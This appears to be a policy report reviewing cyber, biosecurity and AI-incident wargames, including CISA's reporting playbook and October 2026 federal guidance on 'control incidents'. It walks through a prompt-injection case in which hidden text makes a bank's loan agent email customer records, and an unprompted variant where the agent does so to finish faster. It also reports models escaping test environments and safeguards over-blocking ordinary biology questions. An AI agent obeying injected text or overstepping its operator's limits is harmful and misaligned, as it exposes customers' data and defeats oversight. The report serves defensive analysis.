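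In the first move, the lawmakers spread their defences across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. In the second, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed, so Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers with the military. In the third, Red Kraken turned to undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, now trying to corrupt the information people used to make decisions.

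Each disruption could be brief. Delays at a few ports can spread to trucks, railways and warehouses, and they occupy senior officials just when the President must decide whether to send forces. CSIS therefore judged the Chinese side's success mainly by how much time it gained.

The rules made a broad defence very difficult. Suppose each side has 20 tokens. If the defenders put two on each target, the attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four. The defenders would need 18 tokens on every target, or 180 in all, to be certain of losing none, because the attacker might put all 20 on one. So it would be unfair to conclude that the lawmakers played badly, and the game is only weak evidence that American defences are badly arranged. The game teaches players to choose which losses they can accept. A port that can go back to paper records within hours, for instance, may need less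 protection than one that can't.

One session can't establish how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, although CSIS concludes that this game did. Red Kraken's choices resembled real operations. The Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon has spent years getting into American infrastructure, and Microsoft reported in 2025 that another, Silk Typhoon, had targeted IT suppliers to reach their customers. But an agent trained on records of past operations will tend to repeat them, and Chinese commanders might do something new in a war. CSIS could test the agent by training it only on operations up to a certain year and seeing how well it predicts the later ones.

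An adaptive opponent is still better than a fixed script, since players find out how an enemy might respond to their choices. CSIS wants Congress to go further and test the relevant parts of bills against such an agent while drafting them. This could expose an obvious gap, such as a grant programme that protects ports but not their software suppliers. It would also give whoever trains the agent some influence over legislation, so Congress would be wise to use agents from more than one organisation.

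### How much human approval can a fast defence afford?

The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 was about what happens when defenders, unlike the lawmakers, don't have time to discuss each move. The Special Competitive Studies Project designed and ran it for the Army, with executives from 14 technology companies and officers from US Cyber Command, which brings together cyber forces from across the military. In Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, officials describe a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 that has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy's AI launches repeated waves of attacks and adapts each one to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for a person to keep up.

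Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said it was unrealistic to tell people in that position to "patch faster". AI already helps the Defense Department detect intrusions, and Brandon Pugh, the Army Secretary's principal cyber adviser, wants agents that can also stop them. He asked whether how much humans are involved should depend on the situation, with more risk accepted in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank's staff are working on a "risk continuum" to define when agents may act by themselves.

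The answer might change in wartime because more alerts would be genuine. Suppose an intrusion does 50 units of damage while an agent waits for approval, and disconnecting a healthy server by mistake does 5. In peacetime, perhaps 1 alert in 100 is genuine. Over 100 alerts, waiting would lead to 50 units of damage and automatic disconnection to 495, so the agent should wait. If 20 alerts in 100 are genuine during a war, waiting would lead to 1,000 units and automatic disconnection to only 400.

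The answer also depends on what the server does. If it carries orders to troops in combat, the harm from disconnecting it by mistake might be 50 instead of 5. The harm from automatic disconnection would then be 4,000, and the agent should wait even in wartime. Commanders would therefore need to decide for each kind of system which actions an agent may take alone, instead of using a single setting for the whole Army. They could make most of these decisions before a war.

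An enemy could also exploit the rule. Once it learned that the Army's agents disconnect any server that looks infected, it could make healthy servers look infected so that the agents shut down the Army's own network. Limiting how many servers the agents may disconnect per hour would contain the damage, but it would also slow their response to a real attack.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't remove the danger, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. In the congressional game, Red Kraken's targets included the approval process. An officer with hundreds of requests an hour will probably approve most of them without much thought. People can add more by reviewing what agents have done and reversing their mistakes. They can reconnect a server but can't undo an attack on a foreign network, so the case for letting agents defend the Army's own computers doesn't extend to letting them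 strike back.

The exercise could not test any of these rules because each executive made suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials, and nobody simulated the fighting in detail. Eubank recorded 19 lessons from the day and said none of them was a product. The Army does plan to buy some of the tools discussed and try them in two cyber defence units, which should produce better evidence than the discussion did. It would learn most by recording how often an agent acts correctly, how often it disrupts a healthy system, and how long a person would have taken to decide.

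### Pressure on Taiwan without a war

The Army's exercise assumed that a cyber war had already begun. According to DiMolfetta, organisers of a Taiwan simulation warned in October 2026 that the United States should also expect and prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off a military conflict.

Pugh's idea of giving agents more freedom only in wartime has a serious problem, because an attacker can try to avoid anything that looks like war. It might interrupt payments one week and mobile phones the next, with neither incident bad enough to change the rules. The threshold would work better if it depended on what was happening to the networks, such as how many systems were under attack and how quickly, rather than on a political decision that a war had begun.

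Taiwan had faced a real case a few months earlier. Over four days in July, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli firm Dream (ChinaTechNews, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). A primary aim was to find weaknesses in the island's energy systems, according to Webster and Wiley's *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan's Energy Vulnerabilities* (2026).

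The head of Taiwan's internet registry thought this was the first publicly known fully automated attack on a government, but Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. The difference matters for defence because an attack that depends on people may pause when they sleep or disagree. Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed it. Without confirmation, a government has little basis for retaliation, though it still has good reason to protect its power stations.

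### Who could give the orders?

The four exercises differ widely in who holds authority. In Cyber Surprise, players advise the President, who is the right person to decide whether to sabotage a Chinese model but can't approve every disconnection of an infected server. The Army's exercise dealt with how much commanders could delegate to software on military networks. The October organisers were concerned with civilian services, where a general's permission for an agent to act would help little.

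The congressional game obscured this difficulty because its players could place a defensive token on freight rail as if the federal government ran the railways. Ports, railways and airports in the United States are largely in private hands. DiMolfetta reports that the lawmakers did have to decide how closely to work with the operators. But no operator could tell them that it had too few engineers or that its contracts prevented it from shutting down. Members of Congress also wouldn't direct the defence in a real crisis. They can do more beforehand, by changing laws and budgets.

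CSIS's proposals mostly address that earlier stage. It wants Congress to renew the law on sharing cyber threat information for a long period instead of repeatedly passing short extensions, and to extend cybersecurity grants for states and localities until 2035. It also wants federal contracts and grants to require secure logins, backups that attackers can't alter, limits on what AI agents may do, a tested way to restore an earlier version of an AI model, and procedures for working by hand.

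Contracts are a sensible tool because they settle what a company must do before a crisis begins. But the military may depend on companies it has no contract with. For example, a shipping firm with a federal contract may rent its scheduling software from a supplier that runs it on another company's cloud. CSIS therefore recommends that CISA and the Department of War map the software, cloud providers and AI systems behind military transport. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend expanding the government's own AI expertise, without which officials would struggle to assess what such a map showed.

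Even good contracts would leave some decisions to be made during the crisis. Suppose Cyber Command sees signs that an attacker has entered a port's scheduling system and wants the system offline within ten minutes. The port's managers may see nothing wrong, and disconnecting would leave ships waiting outside the harbour. They would need to know whether the request was an order, whether they could let their own AI agent carry it out, and who would pay if it was a false alarm. CISA's exercises have covered how companies and agencies share information about AI incidents, and Shamir and colleagues had European officials respond to criminals misusing a government-backed model. It would be useful to rerun the Taiwan crisis with port managers, railway operators and software suppliers playing themselves, with the power to refuse.

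## What have biosecurity exercises found about AI-assisted biological attacks?

Players in biosecurity exercises have mostly accepted that AI could help someone start a pandemic, but they have prioritised different defences. Those at Munich in February 2025 favoured controlling who can use the most powerful AI tools for biology, while those in RAND's Viral Uplift most wanted earlier warning of outbreaks. The evidence that AI could provide such help is mixed. A trial with mid-2025 models found that they gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory, but Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons.

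### A pandemic started by extremists

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Nuclear Threat Initiative's exercise at the Munich Security Conference. Former US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger chaired it. The 14 players included the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute, a former White House counterterrorism official, and two Chinese specialists, from Tsinghua University and the company Concordia AI. Two other players came from Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order.

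The scenario had three moves. In the first, set in July 2026, almost 55,000 people in 13 countries have caught a new virus and 821 have died. The virus shows signs of engineering, and no treatment works. In the second, four weeks later, cases have passed 360,000 and investigators have identified the attackers as an extremist group called KILL-9. Its members include trained virologists, who posed as a biotechnology startup to buy what they needed. They also used biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to make predictions and propose designs. By the third move, in August 2027, more than 850 million people have caught the virus and 60 million have died. A vaccine has just arrived, and the players join an international commission that must recommend how to prevent another attack like this one.

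The death toll is more a product of the scenario's assumptions than a forecast. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte built the epidemic model, but the scenario fixed two of the most important inputs: one in ten infected people becomes severely ill, and nobody gets a vaccine for 400 days. A milder virus or a faster vaccine would have produced a much lower toll.

The players found the scenario plausible, and none of them wanted to wait and see how the risk developed. They disagreed about how much AI changes. Some expected it to let people with far less training do what KILL-9 did. Others replied that AI can't supply equipment, materials or practical skill. One player argued that states need AI less because they already have experts. Another thought AI would help extremist groups more with attack, because they lack expertise, and governments more with defence, because they could use it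 to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster.

### Which safeguards did the Munich players prefer?

The commission considered six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. Players judged each by how well it would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back science.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Players' view |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users show a legitimate purpose before they can use powerful tools | Most promising; feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done well |
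| Incentives | Grants, tax breaks or faster approvals reward good security | Supported, especially within one country |
| Built-in screening | The tool checks its own designs and blocks or flags dangerous ones | Potentially effective, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Researchers agree on voluntary standards | Easy to adopt, but possibly "security theater" |
| Punishment | Governments prosecute offenders or impose sanctions | Sharply divided; many doubted that countries would agree |
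| Limits on training data | Developers need permission to use sensitive biological data | Least support; most players would reject it or explore it only narrowly |

A group like KILL-9, which fooled its suppliers by posing as a startup, might also get past managed access by fooling the company that runs an AI tool. The strictest version that Severance and colleagues describe would check a user's institution, scientific credentials and project documents. KILL-9 had a company and real virologists, so only a close look at the project might have stopped it. Managed access also can't restrict a tool that anyone can already download.

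The players argued against data limits because huge amounts of biological data are already public. That is a good objection to limiting old data, but they said little about data that companies hold privately or that scientists have yet to collect. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a specialist who wants only legitimate scientists to have access to the datasets most open to misuse. This could still work for new data.

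Players also wanted the developers of these tools to lead in setting standards. Several cited the companies that make DNA to order, which set up voluntary screening of their customers and orders. Two of the 14 players came from that industry, so the example was likely to come up. However, *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), FP Analytics' report on an earlier Munich exercise, points out that the screening is legally optional and that a buyer can avoid it by choosing a less scrupulous seller.

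Severance and colleagues themselves recommend a larger role for governments. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards, and national AI safety institutes to cover biology and test the safeguards that companies propose. They also call for wider use of AI in disease surveillance and vaccine development, and for a global platform to spread good practice. The players also wanted an international forum, though few wanted a new treaty body. One candidate is a forum that the Nuclear Threat Initiative itself set up.

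### An accident in RAND's Viral Uplift

In Viral Uplift, an accident starts a pandemic of an AI-generated virus, but several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that the 119 players' advice consistently depended on a few judgments.

One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A rough formula shows why this matters:

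expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success.

A force multiplier raises the first two terms. If AI made each attempt 40 percent more likely to succeed, expected harm would rise by 40 percent, and governments could respond by expanding existing measures, such as securing laboratories and watching extremist groups. A game changer might raise the last term tenfold, for example by producing a virus that existing vaccines and tests don't cover. Governments would then need new kinds of tests and vaccines more than extra laboratory guards. Harvard's Belfer Center sees lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk, and AI-assisted design of pathogens as the most serious long-term risk. If so, both camps could be right at different times.

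Players also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on specific dangerous actors. Restricting a model affects everyone who uses it, including people unknown to intelligence agencies, but it mostly inconveniences harmless users. Targeting specific actors avoids this, but it works only if the government knows whom to look for. It would also miss accidents at well-meaning laboratories, like the one that begins this scenario.

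The two approaches can complement each other. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. A company that monitors for such requests can stop the conversation and may also give investigators a lead, but it can't do either when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

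Players also disagreed about deterrence, because they had to decide what a rival would have to do before the United States threatened or used force. A government could set the threshold at building a suitable laboratory, making a dangerous virus or releasing one. An early threshold might prevent a weapon from being made, but vaccine development involves much of the same work, so the government could end up threatening innocent research. A later threshold is easier to justify, but the virus may have already spread by the time a rival crosses it.

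The accident makes this harder still, because a government that expects retaliation for a leak has a reason to hide it, and other countries then lose days to prepare. Promising leniency to a government that reports quickly would help, but it might also let an attacker pass off a deliberate release as an accident. Neither threat would do much to deter a group like KILL-9, whose members expected to survive the pandemic on a well-stocked compound.

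Finally, players weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. AI companies already face this tradeoff. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 switched users to a less capable model when they asked certain biology questions, including some ordinary ones about symptoms or test results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85 percent. Axios reports that the company still withholds some research abilities from general users of its most capable model, including protein design, an important step in developing drugs. A university chemist with no interest in weapons therefore gets a weaker tool unless the company vets her.

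### Why did early warning come first?

The Viral Uplift players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. This is a sensible choice because a system that spots an unusual disease is useful whether the disease came from a terrorist, a foreign laboratory or an animal, and whether or not AI was involved. Surveillance also puts no restrictions on scientists or AI companies.

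In the Munich scenario, cases rose from 54,712 to 363,333 in the 28 days between the first two moves, doubling about every ten days. At that rate, officials warned 20 days earlier would face an outbreak a quarter of the size. Fewer than 10,000 people had died by the second move, less than 0.1 percent of the scenario's final death toll.

But a warning saves lives only if someone can act on it. In the Munich model, social distancing and masks begin on day 30 and cut transmission by 40 percent, yet tens of millions of people still die before the vaccine arrives.

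Some kinds of surveillance would also give less warning than players might hope. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways to detect a new disease: looking for unusual patterns of symptoms, collecting data from wearable sensors and sampling the environment. Environmental sampling was fastest and wearables came second, but both lost their advantage when a disease spread very easily or caused marked symptoms, and an engineered virus could well do either.

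The ranking probably also reflects the scenario, since players want to know where a virus is once it has escaped. The Munich players spent their last move on a commission of inquiry tasked with preventing misuse, so they talked about access to AI tools. Neither result shows whether early warning is worth more than managed access. To compare them, an organiser would have to ask one group to divide a fixed budget between the two.

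### Exercises before and since

FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran its exercise in Munich in February 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. The 24 participants played governments, international bodies, drug companies and AI firms. In the first move, a new respiratory disease killed a fifth of those it infected. Teams playing Africa's disease control agency and India looked for vaccines and respirators, while those playing the World Health Organization and the AI firms tried to counter rumours about AI-designed vaccines.

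In the second move, a vaccine has eased the crisis, and intelligence agencies find that an anarchist group made the virus with the help of AI tools and disgruntled scientists. The discussion then turned to security, and several teams, including the one playing China, began treating the virus as a weapon of mass destruction. The team playing the UN disarmament office opened an investigation but warned that attribution would be difficult because the group had drawn on several countries. The team playing the African agency objected that poorer countries had produced neither the virus they were suffering from nor the technology used to make it.

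Hebbeler's *Bringing the 100 Days Mission to the Munich Security Conference* ties the exercise to CEPI's goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The 2025 scenario, with its 400-day wait, illustrates the possible consequences of missing that goal.

Later the same month, scientists in Trieste held a mock meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The convention had no such body, and its members were considering one. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, organized the exercise for 38 participants from 32 countries and chose AI as the test topic. The Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that participants suggested regular reviews of AI, a plain guide for governments and a temporary working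 group on risks such as AI-assisted protein design. They deliberately made no formal recommendations.

The format showed that scientists from very different countries could agree on a common description of the problem, but that the process might be slow. Participants in an online meeting chose the questions in November 2023, and the smaller group took them up 15 weeks later, a period in which AI companies can release several models.

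Public exercises from 2026 have been less specific about AI. In June, CEPI, RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center gathered defence and health leaders in Malaysia for an exercise in which a disease of unknown origin broke out on a docked naval vessel and at a music festival in a port city. Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria report in *New models of health-defence collaboration* that both groups gave top priority to sustained investment in vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, which is unsurprising because the exercise was about the 100-day goal. They also wanted early warning systems and agreements, made before a crisis, on sharing supplies and staff.

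*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes a RAND workshop in January where 22 specialists worked in small teams on ways to reduce the risks from AI in biology. Like the participants in the Trieste meeting, they were designing safeguards rather than playing a crisis game.

### Can AI help a beginner?

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios distort policy. The Munich players called their scenario realistic, but a frightening script may have shaped that view, as in RAND's 1995 cyber exercises.

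Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

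This doesn't show that the AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

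AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

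The two results are consistent if laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show someone doing the work. Beginners may also not notice when an AI model is wrong.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on such unwritten skills as a safeguard creates a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher, but explosives are a different problem from viruses, and one success is little evidence of how many others would fail.

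The trial also left out important parts of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials or combine the steps into one project, so even their low success rate may overstate what a real beginner could achieve. But a real attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

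### What about newer models?

Developers have become more worried since that trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the higher one if it can replace the very rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

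Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 that September in the model's *System Card* (2026). The company treated the model as past the lower threshold as a precaution, because it wasn't fully confident that the model had crossed it. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model typically said it saved them meaningful time, but none rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model tended to present optimistic plans and guessed numbers as if they were reliable. Experienced users caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward.

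That weakness would hurt a lone beginner much more than KILL-9, whose virologists could check the model's work. The Hong trial is therefore only indirect evidence about the Munich scenario. A group with trained members needs help with the gaps in its knowledge, and another of Anthropic's tests suggests that AI can fill some of them. In a 16-hour tabletop exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI for comparison, and the teams only wrote plans, so they didn't face the practical difficulties that defeated most participants in the Hong trial.

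Viral Uplift assumes more, because its virus is AI-generated. The Washington Examiner's *New AI-generated viruses spark biosafety fears* (2026) reports that scientists can now use AI to create viruses that don't exist in nature. Designing one that spreads among people and causes a pandemic would be much harder. Anthropic's judgment about the higher threshold suggests that its models can't yet replace the experts this would require.

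Outsiders have little independent evidence for checking that judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on tests with human participants, and that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. Repeating the Hong trial with current models and more people would be expensive but would show more about beginners than another round of written questions.

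Governments will probably have to act before they have such evidence. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The Munich players similarly wanted an international forum to discuss which levels of AI capability should prompt immediate intervention.

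An exercise could test such a trigger by starting before anyone is ill. For example, a developer might report that its new model has probably passed the higher threshold, while two outside reviewers disagree and a rival plans to release a similar model for anyone to download the following month. Players would have to decide whether to restrict the models, pay for more surveillance or wait for another test. They would also have to explain any restriction to scientists who had lost a useful tool as a precaution against an attack that might never happen.

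## What did the US government's AI security incident exercises produce?

CISA's two exercises in 2024 helped the agency write a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. CISA published the playbook in January 2025 and promised regular updates, but there is no public sign of a revised version. Companies can use the playbook to report that hackers have tampered with an AI system, but it contains no procedure for a system that misbehaves without being hacked. Federal agencies issued guidance on that problem in October 2026, after models from several companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

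### Reston and San Francisco

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies, ran both exercises. The June session at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, had three modules. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies took part and that the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. The participants CISA named include large companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and four smaller firms that specialise in securing AI (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence).

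One aim was to agree on what an AI incident is. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that it could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. For example, someone might secretly corrupt a bank's fraud-detection model, or break into a payroll program that an AI wrote. The definition is very broad, because it covers more ordinary hacking as AI writes more software. But it gave the players a common starting point, which Romans thought they needed because some of the AI companies had never worked with the JCDC.

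CISA wanted to explore information sharing, see how companies would respond to an incident that unfolded in several stages, and find gaps in their plans.

Romans told Axios that the Reston exercise explored the "threats we are seeing now", while RAND's AGI games are set a year or more ahead. Focusing on current threats made sense for CISA, which wanted a usable plan within months. But the plan would mostly suit the threats of 2024, when officials were more worried about attacks on AI systems than attacks by them.

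Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other exercise in San Francisco that autumn. Players faced an AI security incident aimed at financial services, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so roughly 100 attended in San Francisco unless many went to both.

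### What did the exercises change?

CISA was already planning the playbook when it held the Reston exercise, but Axios reports that feedback from the two sessions inspired much of the document. Outsiders can't trace that influence line by line because CISA's web page on the exercises includes the Reston scenario but not the San Francisco scenario or the draft playbook that players tested there.

The clearest result was that participants learned whom to call. Romans said the Reston session helped CISA identify the right contacts at companies for an AI incident, and helped companies identify theirs in government. A company that already knows the right official doesn't have to spend the first day of an attack looking for them.

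Participants also thought the exercises built trust. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that companies could look officials "in the eye" and see that they would use shared information as expected. Wenger and the officials had helped make the playbook, so they had an interest in praising the process. A better test of trust would be whether, after taking part, companies reported more incidents or reported them sooner.

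Contacts and trust also depend on particular people staying in their jobs. CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office. The agency's director, Jen Easterly, and other senior officials were due to leave on inauguration day, and some Republican senators wanted to abolish the agency. Easterly said most of its 3,400 employees would remain. Scale AI's head of security promised to keep sharing information even if the programme ended.

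### How a report passes through the playbook

The full playbook has one checklist for attacks and another for newly discovered weaknesses. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) combines them into a single list under nine headings. An invented example shows how it would work.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to read loan applications. On Monday an applicant uploads a document containing instructions in white text, which people can't see but the agent can read. The agent obeys them and emails 400 customers' records to an outside address. The bank's security staff notice the emails on Tuesday. Their report might look like this:

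| What CISA asks about | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| The incident, and how sure the company is | Confirmed attack, which the bank discovered itself |
| How the company detected it | Unusual outgoing emails, with their times and destination |
| Weaknesses in the system | The agent treats text in uploaded documents as instructions |
| The AI system | Model name, version and developer, and the agent software around it |
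| Victims | 400 customers, whose financial records left the bank; moderate harm |
| Wider effects | Other users of the same agent software may be at risk |
| Fixes | The bank has cut off the agent's email access but hasn't repaired the weakness |
| The attacker | Unknown; the method was prompt injection |
| Technical evidence | The hidden text and the agent's response to it |

The bank can email this to the JCDC or use CISA's encrypted web form. A JCDC member that uses the form should also email its JCDC contact. If the bank's engineers know a little-known way to repeat the attack, CISA wants them to report it through a separate vulnerability page, since the details could help other attackers. The bank can mark its report to limit who else may see it. It doesn't need to answer every question, because CISA prefers an early, incomplete report to a full one that arrives too late.

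CISA then sorts the report, checks it, and combines it with other information. Analysts might find that a credit union reported the same outside address last week. They would remove the bank's name, and CISA could then warn other likely victims, give banks a way to detect the hidden text, or work with others to disrupt the attacker's email account. It can do several of these at once, and it may ask the bank more questions.

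CISA's fact sheet sets no deadline for any of these steps. In a 2025 CyberScoop commentary, *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, Sam Kinch wrote that reports from companies and state and local governments had often taken weeks or months to pass from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to US Cyber Command and the FBI. Kinch had previously worked for both the department and Cyber Command. If the attacker in the example tried one new bank a day, a three-week delay would leave 21 more banks exposed before Cyber Command and the FBI knew about the method.

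### Why would a company report anything?

Reporting mostly helps other companies. Suppose the bank loses 10 units in legal risk and staff time by reporting, CISA's advice is worth 4 units to the bank, and the warning saves 20 other banks 2 units each. The benefits would total 44 units, more than the 10 lost, but the bank would end up 6 units worse off. If legal protection reduced the 10-unit loss to 3, reporting would be in the bank's own interest.

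That protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, regulators can't use the shared information to take enforcement action against the bank, and journalists and competitors can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. The bank also keeps its rights over trade secrets and confidential legal advice, and is protected from liability when it shares through the official process. Kinch recalls that after the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, many firms worried that reporting an incident to federal agencies would expose their data or get them into trouble with regulators.

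But the act covers only signs of a cyber threat and measures to defend against one. The hidden text and the attacker's address should qualify. A general description of how the bank trained its agent might not, so the bank's lawyers would have to review the report before sending it. The protection also depends on the act staying in force, and CSIS wants Congress to renew it for longer. If it lapsed, the bank would have a good reason to keep quiet.

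### When there is no attacker

Now suppose there was no hidden text, and the agent emailed the customer records to an outside service because it had worked out that this would let it finish its task faster. The customers lose just as much privacy, but the playbook is far less useful.

CISA excludes AI safety from the playbook, including risks to "human life, health, property, or the environment", and says organisations should follow their own procedures for such risks. Several checklist questions are about an attacker, such as who it was, what tools they used and whether they tried to cover their tracks. Other questions would still be useful, such as which outside systems the model could reach. The bank could email CISA anyway, since the agency welcomes any information. But neither the bank nor the model's developer would learn from the checklist how to stop the agent, who should decide to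 shut it down, or when it would be safe to restart it. The legal protection might not apply either, because an agent's bad decision isn't obviously a cyber threat.

The change in the playbook's title reflects this narrower scope. CISA had planned an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" but published an "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". The narrower focus is understandable, because defending against cyberattacks is CISA's job and it had years of experience with them. But the playbook would have given the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency very little help once they learned that nobody was directing the agents.

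A 60-minute exercise from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, defines AI incidents more broadly. In slides for the exercise, In-Q-Tel (2026) includes both deliberate attacks and unintended failures, and lists "unauthorized decisions" among the failures. A bank could therefore use the exercise to rehearse both versions of the example.

### The guidance of October 2026

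The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed the missing case in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST is the government's standards institute, and the NSA is its electronic intelligence agency. The three agencies use "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) describes this change as the government's new preference.

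The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and, by doing so, breaks its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies treat an agent that follows an attacker's hidden text as instructed, so the original bank example would not primarily be a control incident. The version without an attacker would be one if the agent had broken the bank's limits. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which an agent almost causes a control incident, so that companies can learn from problems they caught in time.

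The ten recommended practices cover preparation through reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit how agents communicate with one another, and build ways to stop them quickly. They should decide in advance how to grade an incident's severity, and run drills for detecting, ending and reporting incidents. The agencies also want developers to notify the government and coordinate with anyone affected. Johnson adds that company leaders should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that developers shouldn't rely only on other AI systems to monitor models during testing.

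This guidance is much closer to what a developer would need when its model misbehaves, but it too is voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, though the agencies say some of it may also apply to organisations that use them. It came after the summer's escapes rather than after an exercise. If CISA had included an agent that misbehaved without an attacker in the San Francisco scenario, players might have noticed the gap almost two years earlier. They might also have dismissed the idea as far-fetched, since the companies had not yet had incidents like those of 2026.

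Separate guidance is hard to use before the cause of an incident is known. On Tuesday morning, the bank sees only that its agent has sent records to a strange address. It may need days to find the white text or establish that there wasn't any, and until then it can't tell which guidance applies. Investigators may also have to connect two reports of the same incident. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's server, the developer has had a control incident and the other company has suffered a cyberattack, possibly without knowing that an AI was responsible. A single form would help with both problems if it accepted "we don't know yet" as an answer to whether there was an attacker.

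### What has happened to the playbook?

It is unclear whether any company has used the playbook in a real incident. Even if many had, the public might not know, because the process is designed to keep company names private. CISA could publish aggregate figures without identifying anyone, such as how many AI reports it received, how long they took to reach other agencies and how often they led to a warning.

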